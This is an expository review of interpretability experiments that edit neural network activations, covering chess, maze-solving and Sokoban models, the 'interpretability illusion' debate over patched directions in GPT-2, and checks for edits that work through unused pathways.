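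Karvonen also edited the model's representation of the board. To erase the piece that the model was about to move, he subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square from the activations, then sampled five new moves. Over 5,000 positions, 92.0% of the larger model's moves were legal on the board without the piece, compared with 40.5% when he left the activations unchanged. However, after he erased a pawn on c2, the probe also showed the other white pawns less distinctly.

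The effect of an edit also depended on the layer. In the smaller model, editing the fifth layer alone gave 85.5% legal moves, but editing the eighth and last gave 42.5%, hardly more than the 41.0% without an edit. This helps to interpret a claim in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that the board has little causal role in most of its models. The claim rests partly on the finding that the changes to an activation that would most improve the probe's output are almost perpendicular to those that would most improve the next-token prediction. But the researchers measured this at the last layer, by which point a model may have finished using its board, as Othello-GPT apparently has.

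Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, repeated the test on a 12-layer model trained on 94 million Lichess games. They report a success rate of 88% for edits with linear probes and 41% with sparse autoencoders. This rate is the average total probability that the model gives to tokens that form part of a legal move on the edited board, not the share of edits that worked.

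Suppose the model gives 0.60 to moving a bishop, 0.39 to other legal moves and 0.01 to illegal ones. If the experimenter deletes the bishop from the target board but leaves the activations alone, the model already scores 0.39. The real model averaged 41.0% without any edit to its activations, so the sparse autoencoder edits, which scored about the same, were almost useless. The linear edits closed about four fifths of the gap between 41.0% and the model's usual 99.7%.

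Random vectors of the same length as the linear edits left the model's top prediction unchanged in 98.75% of cases, so the size of the edit can't explain its effect. But the model could score highly without recomputing the whole position. If it only stopped moving the deleted piece, it could still give most of its probability to legal moves.

In a more demanding example, White's pawn had moved to e4 and Black's to d5, and the model gave 75.8% of its probability to the capture on d5. The researchers then moved black pawns on the internal board so that d5 was empty and one stood on e5, directly in front of the white pawn, which left the white pawn with no legal move. The model gave that pawn almost no probability, even though the edit had not changed e4, and gave 76% to the pawn on d2. This is the expected result if the model works out legal moves from the board, but it is a single case.

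The researchers found directions for the sparse autoencoder edits in two ways. They trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's code and translated its weights back into the residual stream, and they separately compared average codes with and without a given piece on a square. Davis and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders failed because they learn directions that reconstruct activations well, which need not correspond to pieces and squares. Linear edits worked on the same network, so the failure is evidence against these directions, not against the existence of an internal board.

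### Smaller edits after the opening

The right size for an edit changes during the game. In *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, Davis and Sukthankar (2025) erased pieces during the first 25 moves of 500 games and varied the size η, which is measured relative to the length of the rescaled activation. An edit that was too small had little effect, while one that was too large damaged the output. At move x, the middle of the range that worked was roughly

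η = 0.3 + 0.7e⁻ˣ.

This gives 0.56 for x = 1, 0.39 for x = 2 and 0.30 from x = 5 onwards. The range also narrowed as the game went on. With an edit of a suitable size, such as 0.3, legal moves received about 92% of the probability on every turn except the first, which needed a larger edit.

The researchers suggest that each new token contributes proportionally less to the residual stream than the tokens before it, so a smaller edit is enough. They think the range narrows because the activations contain finer distinctions later in the game, which a large edit can overwrite. Neither idea has been tested directly. If each token contributed less than the last, the best edit size might also keep shrinking, but the formula is almost flat after move five.

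With η fixed at 1, an edit could work on the first move and fail on the twentieth, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the model stops using its board. The later comparison with sparse autoencoders used a fixed size of 0.5 during roughly the second to ninth moves. This size is above the formula's best value and may have lowered the score of the linear edits.

### Different games that reach the same position

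Davis and colleagues also tested whether the model represents a position the same way regardless of the moves that led to it. They took 200,000 move sequences, kept the positions that at least ten of them reached, and compared the final activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In every layer, activations for the same position were more similar than activations in general. The difference grew from 0.24 after the first layer to 0.70 after the last.

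The researchers conclude that the activations don't depend on how a position was reached, but their comparison supports only a weaker claim. Positions that many games share mostly come from openings, so the move sequences leading to them probably also have similar lengths and many moves in common. A stricter test would compare these sequences with others of the same length that lead to a position with just one piece on a different square. The researchers' comparison also doesn't check whether the model predicts the same continuations, as the tests of move orders in Othello do.

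A model of human chess should keep some of the move history. Whether a player may castle depends on whether the king and rook have moved, which the arrangement of pieces doesn't always show. The history also matters for Karvonen's skill estimate, because the best prediction of the next move differs depending on whether strong players or random moves led to the position.

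## A maze solver given more connections than its input can carry

Researchers can give Othello-GPT an unreachable board only by editing its activations. With a maze-solving model, they can add a new passage either by writing it into the input or by editing the activations, and compare the results.

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, tested two small transformers by adding extra passages either to the input or to the activations. One of the models could sometimes use an extra passage switched on in its activations, but failed when the input listed the same passage.

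### Mazes written as lists

Each maze is a grid of cells with connections between some neighbouring cells. The input lists the connections in random order and then names the start and the target. The model has to continue with the cells on the shortest path. Every cell has its own token, so a connection takes up four tokens, including the semicolon:

(1,2) ↔ (1,3) ;

The training mazes had no loops, so each had only one solution. Some were 5×5 grids with all cells connected, and others were 6×6 grids with sparser connections. The researchers placed both kinds inside a 7×7 grid, so that the training data included the token for every cell of a 7×7 maze but no full maze of that size.

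A larger maze has a longer list of connections. Connecting n cells without loops takes n − 1 connections, so a 5×5 maze has 24 and a 7×7 maze has 48. At four tokens per connection, the lists are 96 and 192 tokens long.

Spies and colleagues trained many models and studied the best one for each of two ways of representing position. Both have six layers. One, Stan, uses learned position embeddings, which add a separately trained vector to the token at each position. The other, Terry, uses rotary embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so position affects how well a query matches a key only through the distance between their tokens. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry solved 94.3%.

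Stan has vectors for 512 positions, so a 7×7 maze fits into its input. But training changes a position's vector only if some training input is long enough to reach that position. Of the models the researchers trained, only those with rotary embeddings generalised at all to mazes with more connections than the training mazes had.

### From semicolons to a path

In the idealised circuit, attention heads in the first layer gather the two cells of each connection at the semicolon that follows it. Later layers then use the resulting set of connections to find the path.

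The evidence for the first step is good. Three of Stan's eight first-layer heads, and all four of Terry's, attend from a semicolon to the tokens one and three places back, which are the connection's two cells. If we colour the grid like a chessboard, so that every connection joins a light cell to a dark one, one of Stan's three heads mostly attends to cells of one colour and another to cells of the other. The third splits its attention between the two colours or sometimes attends to the second head's colour in its place.

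To find out what the semicolons contain, Spies and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's residual stream after the first layer, then used decision trees to find the features that indicate a particular connection. Terry has a single feature for each connection, while Stan has one specific to the connection and another that accompanies connections in general. The researchers suspect that Stan needs both because it doesn't fully separate connections from positions, and that this is why earlier attempts to edit such models with linear probes failed.

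The researchers also replaced the first-layer heads' outputs at a semicolon with averages from 500 examples that lacked the connection. This changed the features for that connection, which is evidence that the heads help produce them. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) cites a similar finding by Nolte and colleagues, whose maze-solving transformers stored connections at single tokens and had attention heads that followed the maze's layout.

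The second step, "Use the set of connections to find the path", is much less specific. It describes what the later layers achieve but not the components or search method involved, so any algorithm that finds the right path would satisfy it.

### What changes after position 100

The description of the first step leaves out a change in where Stan's heads attend. Up to position 100, they attend one and three tokens back from the semicolon, and after that they attend five and seven tokens back.

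| Distance back from the semicolon | Token at that position |
|---|---|
| 1 | second cell of the connection just listed |
| 3 | first cell of the connection just listed |
| 5 | second cell of the connection before it |
| 7 | first cell of the connection before it |

The semicolon at position 100 ends the 25th connection, so from the 26th onwards each semicolon receives the previous connection instead of its own. In a list of 35 connections, the most that a 6×6 maze without loops can have, the 25th would appear at two semicolons and the 35th at none. The description "gathers each connection at the semicolon that follows it" would be false for the last ten connections, but 34 of the 35 would still reach the later layers. The error would matter only if the 35th connection lay on the path. This calculation assumes that the heads switch cleanly and that no other component compensates.

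Spies and colleagues trace the normal pattern to matches between the position embeddings, but they don't explain why it changes at position 100. The list for a 5×5 maze ends at position 96, so only the 6×6 mazes could have trained Stan on longer lists. Stan may have had less training on the later positions.

*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) analyses heads with learned embeddings that must look back a fixed distance. Far enough beyond the longest training input, neither the current position nor the one the head should attend to has a trained embedding, so the match between them doesn't reflect anything learned about distance. The analysis predicts that attention then stays on a position inside the trained range. In Stan's heads, attention instead keeps moving along with the semicolon. Their embeddings just after position 100 had probably received some training,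 though not enough to keep the pattern intact.

The same paper cites a remedy by Ruoss and colleagues, who assign random position numbers during training so that the later embeddings are trained too. Rotary embeddings avoid untrained vectors, but the arithmetic for induction heads showed that a head's attention to the right token can still weaken as the input gets longer.

### Switching a connection on or off

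To add a connection, Spies and colleagues set its feature to the highest value they had seen in a small sample of mazes. They did this at every semicolon, because a connection that isn't in the list has no semicolon of its own. To remove a connection, they set its feature to zero. They tested 200 examples for each connection and counted an edit as successful if the model's path fitted the altered maze. The success rates cover only mazes the model had solved before the edit. Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's unedited reconstruction did not change the models' behaviour.

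The training mazes had no loops, and each already had a route from the start to the target. A new connection can therefore change the correct path only by creating a loop that provides a shorter route. Because it contains a loop, a maze altered this way is unlike any in training, however many connections it has.

Adding a connection worked in 35% of cases for Stan. Removing one never worked, but this is weak evidence about the edit itself. The removal test needed an input that already included the additional connection, and Stan failed on inputs with more connections than it had seen in training.

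The comparison between adding and removing therefore depends on Terry, where adding was more effective. Spies and colleagues give the size of this difference only in a chart. They suggest that the model relies more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent.

The two edits also differ in strength, which could produce the same result. Adding a connection sets its feature to the highest observed value at every semicolon. Removing one changes only one semicolon in practice, because the feature is almost always zero at the others. After a removal, the connection's two cells also remain in the input, where later layers could read them again. Othello-GPT restored an edited disc in a similar way when earlier positions still held the original information.

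### How much weight 35% bears

Stan fails when the extra connection is added to the input as part of a longer list, but it finds the new path fairly often when the researchers switch the connection on inside the network. Its failure on the longer list therefore can't be entirely because later layers are unable to handle an extra connection or a maze with a loop. In this sense, the path-finding part of the network generalised further than the part that reads the input.

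A success rate of 35% is unlikely to be due to chance. A model unaffected by the edit would give the old path, and a model damaged by it would rarely produce the new path by accident. The figure would be less impressive if the tests included mazes whose shortest path stays the same after the new connection opens, because a model unaffected by the edit would then be counted as succeeding on them.

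The other 65% may be mazes that the path-finding layers can't solve, or the edit may have imitated a real connection poorly. In a maze with 24 connections, each semicolon normally has one connection feature. The edit gives each semicolon a second, so 48 connection features are active, whereas a list with one extra connection would produce 25. The size of the edit also mattered, since edits that set the feature to a fixed value of 10 were mostly less effective. A better edit might therefore succeed more often, so the 35% doesn't measure the share of such mazes that Stan's later layers can solve. Some of the successes may also depend on the normally inactive pathways that Grant and colleagues warn about.

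The two conditions also differ in token positions. Listing another connection makes the input four tokens longer, which moves the start, the target and the path to later positions. Switching the connection on internally doesn't move them. Stan might process the longer list well enough but fail to locate the target, or fail to write out a path, at positions that were rare in training. The result shows that path-finding can handle an additional connection at familiar positions, but not whether it works at unfamiliar ones.

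An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by deleting a dead end far from the route and listing the new connection in its place. This would add a loop to the maze without lengthening the list. If Stan then found the new path, position would be the likely cause of its failures on longer lists. If it still failed, the loop or the way Stan reads the connection would be a more likely cause.

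The 35% is therefore decent evidence that Stan's later layers can use a connection that isn't in the input, but weak evidence about how generally they can do so. It comes from a single model with learned embeddings.

### A Sokoban network whose plans fade

Later studies of maze and planning models don't seem to have repeated this comparison, in which the same unfamiliar state reaches the network once through the input and once through an edit. The nearest case concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), edits to a Sokoban agent's activations made it form and carry out worse plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined how such a network builds its plans and what goes wrong on larger boards.

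The network processes every square of the board with the same weights and carries its activations over from one step to the next. Some of these activations form a map of the plan, in which a high value at a square means a box there will be pushed in a certain direction. The network starts paths at the boxes and the targets and extends them square by square until they meet. Negative values at walls stop a path and can spread back along it, allowing another route to replace it.

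The network was trained on 10×10 boards. It solved one winding level at 20×20 but failed at 30×30 and 40×40. At 40×40, the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. Training had only required weights strong enough for the distances on a small board.

Taufeeque and colleagues then multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2. The network now solved the level at sizes up to 40×40. On a zigzag level, the largest size it could solve rose from 15 to 25. The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but in the appendix's fuller account it is 1.2, and a factor of 1.4 left the plan for the 40×40 level stuck in a loop.

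This experiment changed the weights, not the activations, so it isn't direct evidence about Stan. But it suggests that the two networks fail at different stages. Stan starts to fail on longer inputs, though its path-finding layers can sometimes do more than the input allows. The Sokoban network reads every square the same way on a board of any size, but it is limited in how far it can extend a plan.

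Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the Sokoban network's activations to test whether it chooses the shortest path or the first one it completes. On ordinary levels these are usually the same, because the network extends paths at a limited speed. The researchers made a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and started the network with only two squares missing from each. It chose the longer route. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one. The network seems to prefer whichever path it completes first, and to break ties by the strength of the activations. This evidence comes from a single level built for the test.

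## Edited activations that work through unused pathways

Researchers who edited Othello-GPT's board or switched on a connection in a maze counted an edit as successful if the output changed as the idealised circuit predicts. An edit can pass this test by working through a part of the network that doesn't affect the output on real inputs.

### A network with three hidden numbers

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x). It multiplies the three coordinates by the weights (0, 2, 1) and adds the results, so its output is

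0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x.

The first coordinate varies with the input but has a weight of 0, so it is disconnected from the output. The second has the largest weight but is 0 on every input. Makelov and colleagues call such a coordinate dormant. Only the third carries x to the output.

Activation patching can change an activation along a single direction. If h is the activation being edited, h′ is the activation from another input and v is a vector of length 1, the patch replaces h with

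h + ((h′ − h) · v) v,

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Suppose that h comes from x = 1 and h′ from x = 3, so that h′ − h = (2, 0, 2). With v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the dot product is √2, and the patch adds (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 1).

| Direction of the patch | Edited activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
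| Third coordinate | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

The last patch gives exactly the output for x = 3, although it leaves the third coordinate at 1. The first coordinate differs between the two inputs, and the second turns this difference into a change in the output. Patching either coordinate alone would not change the output. An experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that the network stores x along (1, 1, 0).

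### An MLP that GPT-2 small hardly uses

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit. In this circuit, the S-Inhibition heads record whether the repeated name came first or second, and the Name Mover heads read this record from the residual stream. The ninth layer's MLP lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little to the task.

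The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the output in the desired way. They trained one direction in the MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after that layer. Patching along either should make the model act as if the two names had swapped places and favour the wrong one. The test prompts used new names, places, objects and sentence templates.

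They measured how much of the margin between the two names' logits a patch removed:

1 − (margin after the patch) / (margin before the patch).

A value above 100% means that the model favours the wrong name on average.

| What the researchers patched | Margin removed | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
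| Disconnected part of that direction | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Part of it that the Name Mover Heads' queries can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Remaining part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but passes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation are disconnected from the output. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of the MLP direction, most of the effect disappeared. Replacing the MLP's whole activation, rather than only its component along that direction, made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual-stream direction passed both tests.

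Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the change it produced to the real MLP's output. This removed even more of the margin. The result seems to depend on where the MLP is in the network rather than on what it learned. The residual stream entering the MLP already contains the order of the names, so even random neurons respond to that order, and the output matrix can write a change in almost any direction. The researchers expect to find such directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components.

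### Facts that an edit can change but not locate

GPT-2 XL, a larger model, completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Makelov and colleagues trained directions to change this answer to "Rome", using activations from "The Colosseum is in". They did this for 40 pairs of facts covering eight relations. The patches often changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction. Replacing the whole MLP activation made almost no difference.

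They then studied ROME, a method that changes a fact by adding a simple matrix to one MLP's output weights. Between layers 20 and 35, they could closely imitate ROME's edits by changing activations along a single direction. They scored the result by

(new answer's probability after the edit − before) / (1 − before),

which is 1 if the model becomes certain of the new answer. Without the disconnected part of the direction, every score was below 0.001.

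Unused pathways could explain why ROME works even in layers that don't appear to store the fact, a puzzle that Hase and colleagues reported. An edit that opens an unused pathway is acceptable if the aim is to change the model's answer, but it is poor evidence of where the model stored the old answer.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that these results are facts about representations spread over many neurons, and that natural activations will usually vary along disconnected directions too. The two sides of the disagreement overlap, since Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

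Their main technical argument is that the test for an illusion also rejects good directions. In the three-number network, the third coordinate's direction splits into a connected and a disconnected part:

(0, 0, 1) = (0, 0.4, 0.2) + (0, −0.4, 0.8).

Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with the connected part alone keeps only 20% of the effect for the good direction, but 40% for the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2.

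The calculation uses the connected part at its original length, which is less than 1. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales this part to length 1. Rescaling restores the full effect, because the patch then gives (1, 0.8, 1.4) and an output of 3, contrary to their claim that it makes the loss larger. But the misleading direction has the same connected part after rescaling, so both directions now pass the test. With or without rescaling, the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. The problem is less severe in GPT-2, where an MLP's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

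Calling one direction real and the other an illusion assumes that the original coordinates are the right units, a deeper difficulty that Makelov and colleagues discuss in an appendix. The same three hidden numbers can also be described along rotated axes, the first of which is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activation is then about (0.71x, −1.22x, 0) and the weights are about (1.41, 0, 1.73). Now the supposedly misleading direction carries x, the second coordinate is disconnected and the third is dormant. Makelov and colleagues reply that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, even though attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work.

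Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. They interpret the 4.2% success rate as a failure to find anything, and point out that a patch can remove half the margin by changing a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. That example understates the effect here. The average margin was about 3.3, so removing 46.7% of it lowers the odds on the right name from roughly 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. The right name is still more likely, but Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, since four heads write the signal and three mainly read it.

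The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it might only return the second fact's answer. Wu and colleagues say such a direction should be trained on many examples and tested on others. The experiment still shows that an edit can change an answer through a disconnected direction, but it doesn't show that a more careful search would have chosen that direction.

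When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, their best direction in the residual stream succeeded 70% of the time, while their best direction in the MLP succeeded 4% of the time. Both groups therefore agree that this MLP carries little information about the names' order. Makelov and colleagues have shown that a successful patch doesn't prove that the network normally uses the patched direction. Wu and colleagues have shown that the network may normally use a direction even if part of it is disconnected, and that a partial change in the margin is weak evidence of having located a variable.

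A third possibility is that the MLP contains two signals about the names, which normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely, partly because the effect also appears with random weights.

### How far common edits move activations

Grant and colleagues measured how far edited activations lie from natural ones, mainly with the earth mover's distance. This is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must be moved to match those in another. If the natural values are 0 and 2 and the edited ones are 1 and 3, the distance is 1. As a baseline, they compared natural activations with other natural activations that had the properties the edit was meant to produce.

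They tested mean-difference patching, Boundless DAS and sparse autoencoder reconstruction on Llama language models. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations for two conditions, as Karvonen did with his skill direction. Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to patch, replaces part of an activation with its value from another input.

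In all three, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than the baseline was. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the methods or their conclusions wrong.

### Harmless departures, hidden pathways and dormant behaviour

For a layer with weight matrix W, a departure d from the input activation h is harmless to claims about the layer's output if Wd = 0, because then W(h + d) = Wh. It can still be harmful to a claim about how the layer produces that output.

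In the three-number network, the natural activation for x = 3 is (3, 0, 3), and the misleading patch gave (2, 1, 1), a departure of (−1, 1, −2). Multiplying the departure by the weights and adding gives 0 + 2 − 2 = 0, so it is harmless to the claim that the next layer returns 3, but it is harmful to the claim that the third coordinate carries the answer, because the second coordinate now contributes 2 and the third contributes 2 less. The patch along the third coordinate gave (1, 0, 3), a departure of (−2, 0, 0), which doesn't change any of the three contributions.

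Grant and colleagues worry mainly about hidden pathways that only an edit activates. They illustrate this with a network that adds up the outputs of three ReLU neurons and chooses class A if the total is positive. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The third neuron adds the first two coordinates and subtracts the last two, so it outputs zero on all four activations.

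The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network switches to class A. Only the third neuron is active after this edit, and it never contributes to choosing class A on natural activations. The same edit also works on the second class B activation, but through the first neuron, which responds to some natural class A activations. A success rate of 100% would not show that the edit works through a different neuron in each case.

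An edit can also cause dormant changes in behaviour, which appear only in certain contexts. Grant and colleagues add a class C to the network, whose score is the third neuron's output plus a context value minus 1. After the first edit, the network chooses A when the context value is 0.5 but C when it is 0.9. Without the edit, it wouldn't choose C at either value. An experimenter who tested only at 0.5 would miss the change.

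### A training loss that keeps edits closer to natural activations

To reduce departures, Grant and colleagues add a counterfactual latent loss to the training of DAS. Suppose a patch is meant to produce an activation in which one variable has the value u and another the value w. They average natural activations with those two values to get a target, c. If e is the edited activation, the loss is

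½ × ‖e − c‖² − ½ × (cosine similarity of e and c).

The total training loss is the usual DAS loss plus this term multiplied by an adjustable weight. On a Llama-based model with seven billion parameters, small values of that weight reduced the earth mover's distance without making the patches less successful.

A modified version applies the loss only along the directions that DAS identifies as affecting the output. It worked without the usual DAS loss in a test on artificial activations with ten classes, two features that mattered and 16 dimensions of noise.

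| Training | Distance along the two features | Success rate of patches |
|---|---|---|
| Usual DAS loss | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| Counterfactual latent loss | 0.007 | 99.88% |

The new loss reduced the distance by 78%. Directions trained with it also transferred better from widely spaced classes to closely spaced ones, and vice versa. Across 30 training runs, distance explained 73% of the variation in success on the new classes. The practical gain was small, though, because on the fitted line, lowering the distance by 0.025 raises the success rate by less than one percentage point.

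These experiments measured distance and success, but not how many patches worked through hidden pathways before and after the change. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance only lowers the risk. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) makes the same criticism, that the loss shrinks departures in general without targeting the harmful ones.

### Checking the distance

It is easy to report how far edited activations are from natural ones, and a large distance is a useful warning. But distance can't identify the misleading edit even in the three-number network, where natural activations have the form (t, 0, t). The misleading edit gives (2, 1, 1), which is 1.22 from the nearest natural activation. This is closer than the result of patching the third coordinate, (1, 0, 3), which is 1.41 away.

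Cosine similarity can also miss an unusual edit if activations from unrelated inputs are already very similar. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares edited activations in the language model Gemma 3 with the originals. Their cosine similarity stayed above 0.99, and their lengths changed by at most 10%. However, activations from different natural inputs were just as similar, with 90% of pairs having a cosine similarity between 0.997 and 1.000. The study has better evidence against the edits working by general disruption, because edits at other token positions moved the activations about as far without having the same effect. A hidden pathway at the one position that mattered could still produce this pattern.

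*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, automates the check. It flags an activation if its Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much natural activations vary in each direction, exceeds 2. It then labels a flagged edit as harmful if the edit's effect is at least a tenth of the difference between the model's outputs on the two original inputs. This second step would label as harmful any successful edit that lands off the manifold, including the one along the third coordinate. The threshold of 2 also looks too low for activations with many dimensions, unless the software first adjusts for the number of dimensions. For normally distributed vectors with 768 dimensions, a typical natural activation has a Mahalanobis distance of about √768, or 28.

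### Checking the route

A more direct check is to record which neurons or directions an edit activates and look for the same activity on real inputs. Makelov and colleagues did this for the MLP in GPT-2. On real prompts, its output along the direction that the Name Mover Heads read was nearly the same for the two name orders. After the patch, the difference between the orders was large but reversed. A related test is to replace the component's whole activation with one from a real input, which avoids combining values from different inputs inside that component.

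The result of the check depends on the coordinates the investigator chooses. In the original coordinates of the three-number network, the misleading edit raises the dormant coordinate from 0 to 1, and the edit along the third coordinate leaves it at 0. On the rotated axes, the misleading edit leaves the dormant coordinate at 0, and the other edit raises it to 1.15. The check is therefore more convincing for neurons and attention heads, because there is an independent reason to treat them as units.

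A pathway can also be active on real inputs without affecting the output. In another example from Grant and colleagues, the weights are (1, −1, ½, ½), and the first two coordinates are always equal on natural data, so their contributions cancel and the last two coordinates determine the output. Patching the second coordinate from (3, 3, −1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (1, 3, 1, 1). This changes the output from 1 to −1, which is the output for the source input. An investigator would find the second coordinate active on all the natural inputs and might wrongly accept the result.

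Researchers can also mistake an active direction for a dormant one. A direction that is inactive on a few templates about names may be active on other text, so "dormant" always refers to a particular set of inputs.

### Checking with edits near natural values

If an edit still works after experimenters move the edited activation closer to natural ones, a hidden pathway becomes a less likely explanation. They can do this by making the edit smaller, averaging natural activations, training with the counterfactual latent loss, or projecting the edited activation onto the natural ones.

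An edit that stops working after projection is harder to interpret. In the network with classes A and B, Grant and colleagues project the edited activations onto the line between the two natural class A activations. Both land on (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the network no longer chooses class A, even though this point is the exact average of the two natural activations. The projection also removes the effect of the second edit, which had worked through a neuron that is active on natural data. Grant and colleagues nevertheless take the failure as confirmation that the original effect came from leaving the manifold.

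Even a successful edit that stays on the manifold can't show which coordinate the next layer reads, as in the earlier example of two activations that are always equal. In the three-number network, patching along (1, 0, 1)/√2 turns (1, 0, 1) into the natural activation (3, 0, 3), which changes the first and third coordinates together. Testing the edit in several contexts helps to find dormant changes in behaviour, but Grant and colleagues point out that nobody can test every context.

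Researchers need cases with known answers to find out how often such checks fail. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* provides some by adding pathways to real models. These pathways don't change the model's computation on the benchmark prompts. Because the researchers added the pathways themselves, they know which edits succeed for the wrong reason and can score detection methods against those known answers. A detector that finds planted pathways might still miss ones that arise in training.
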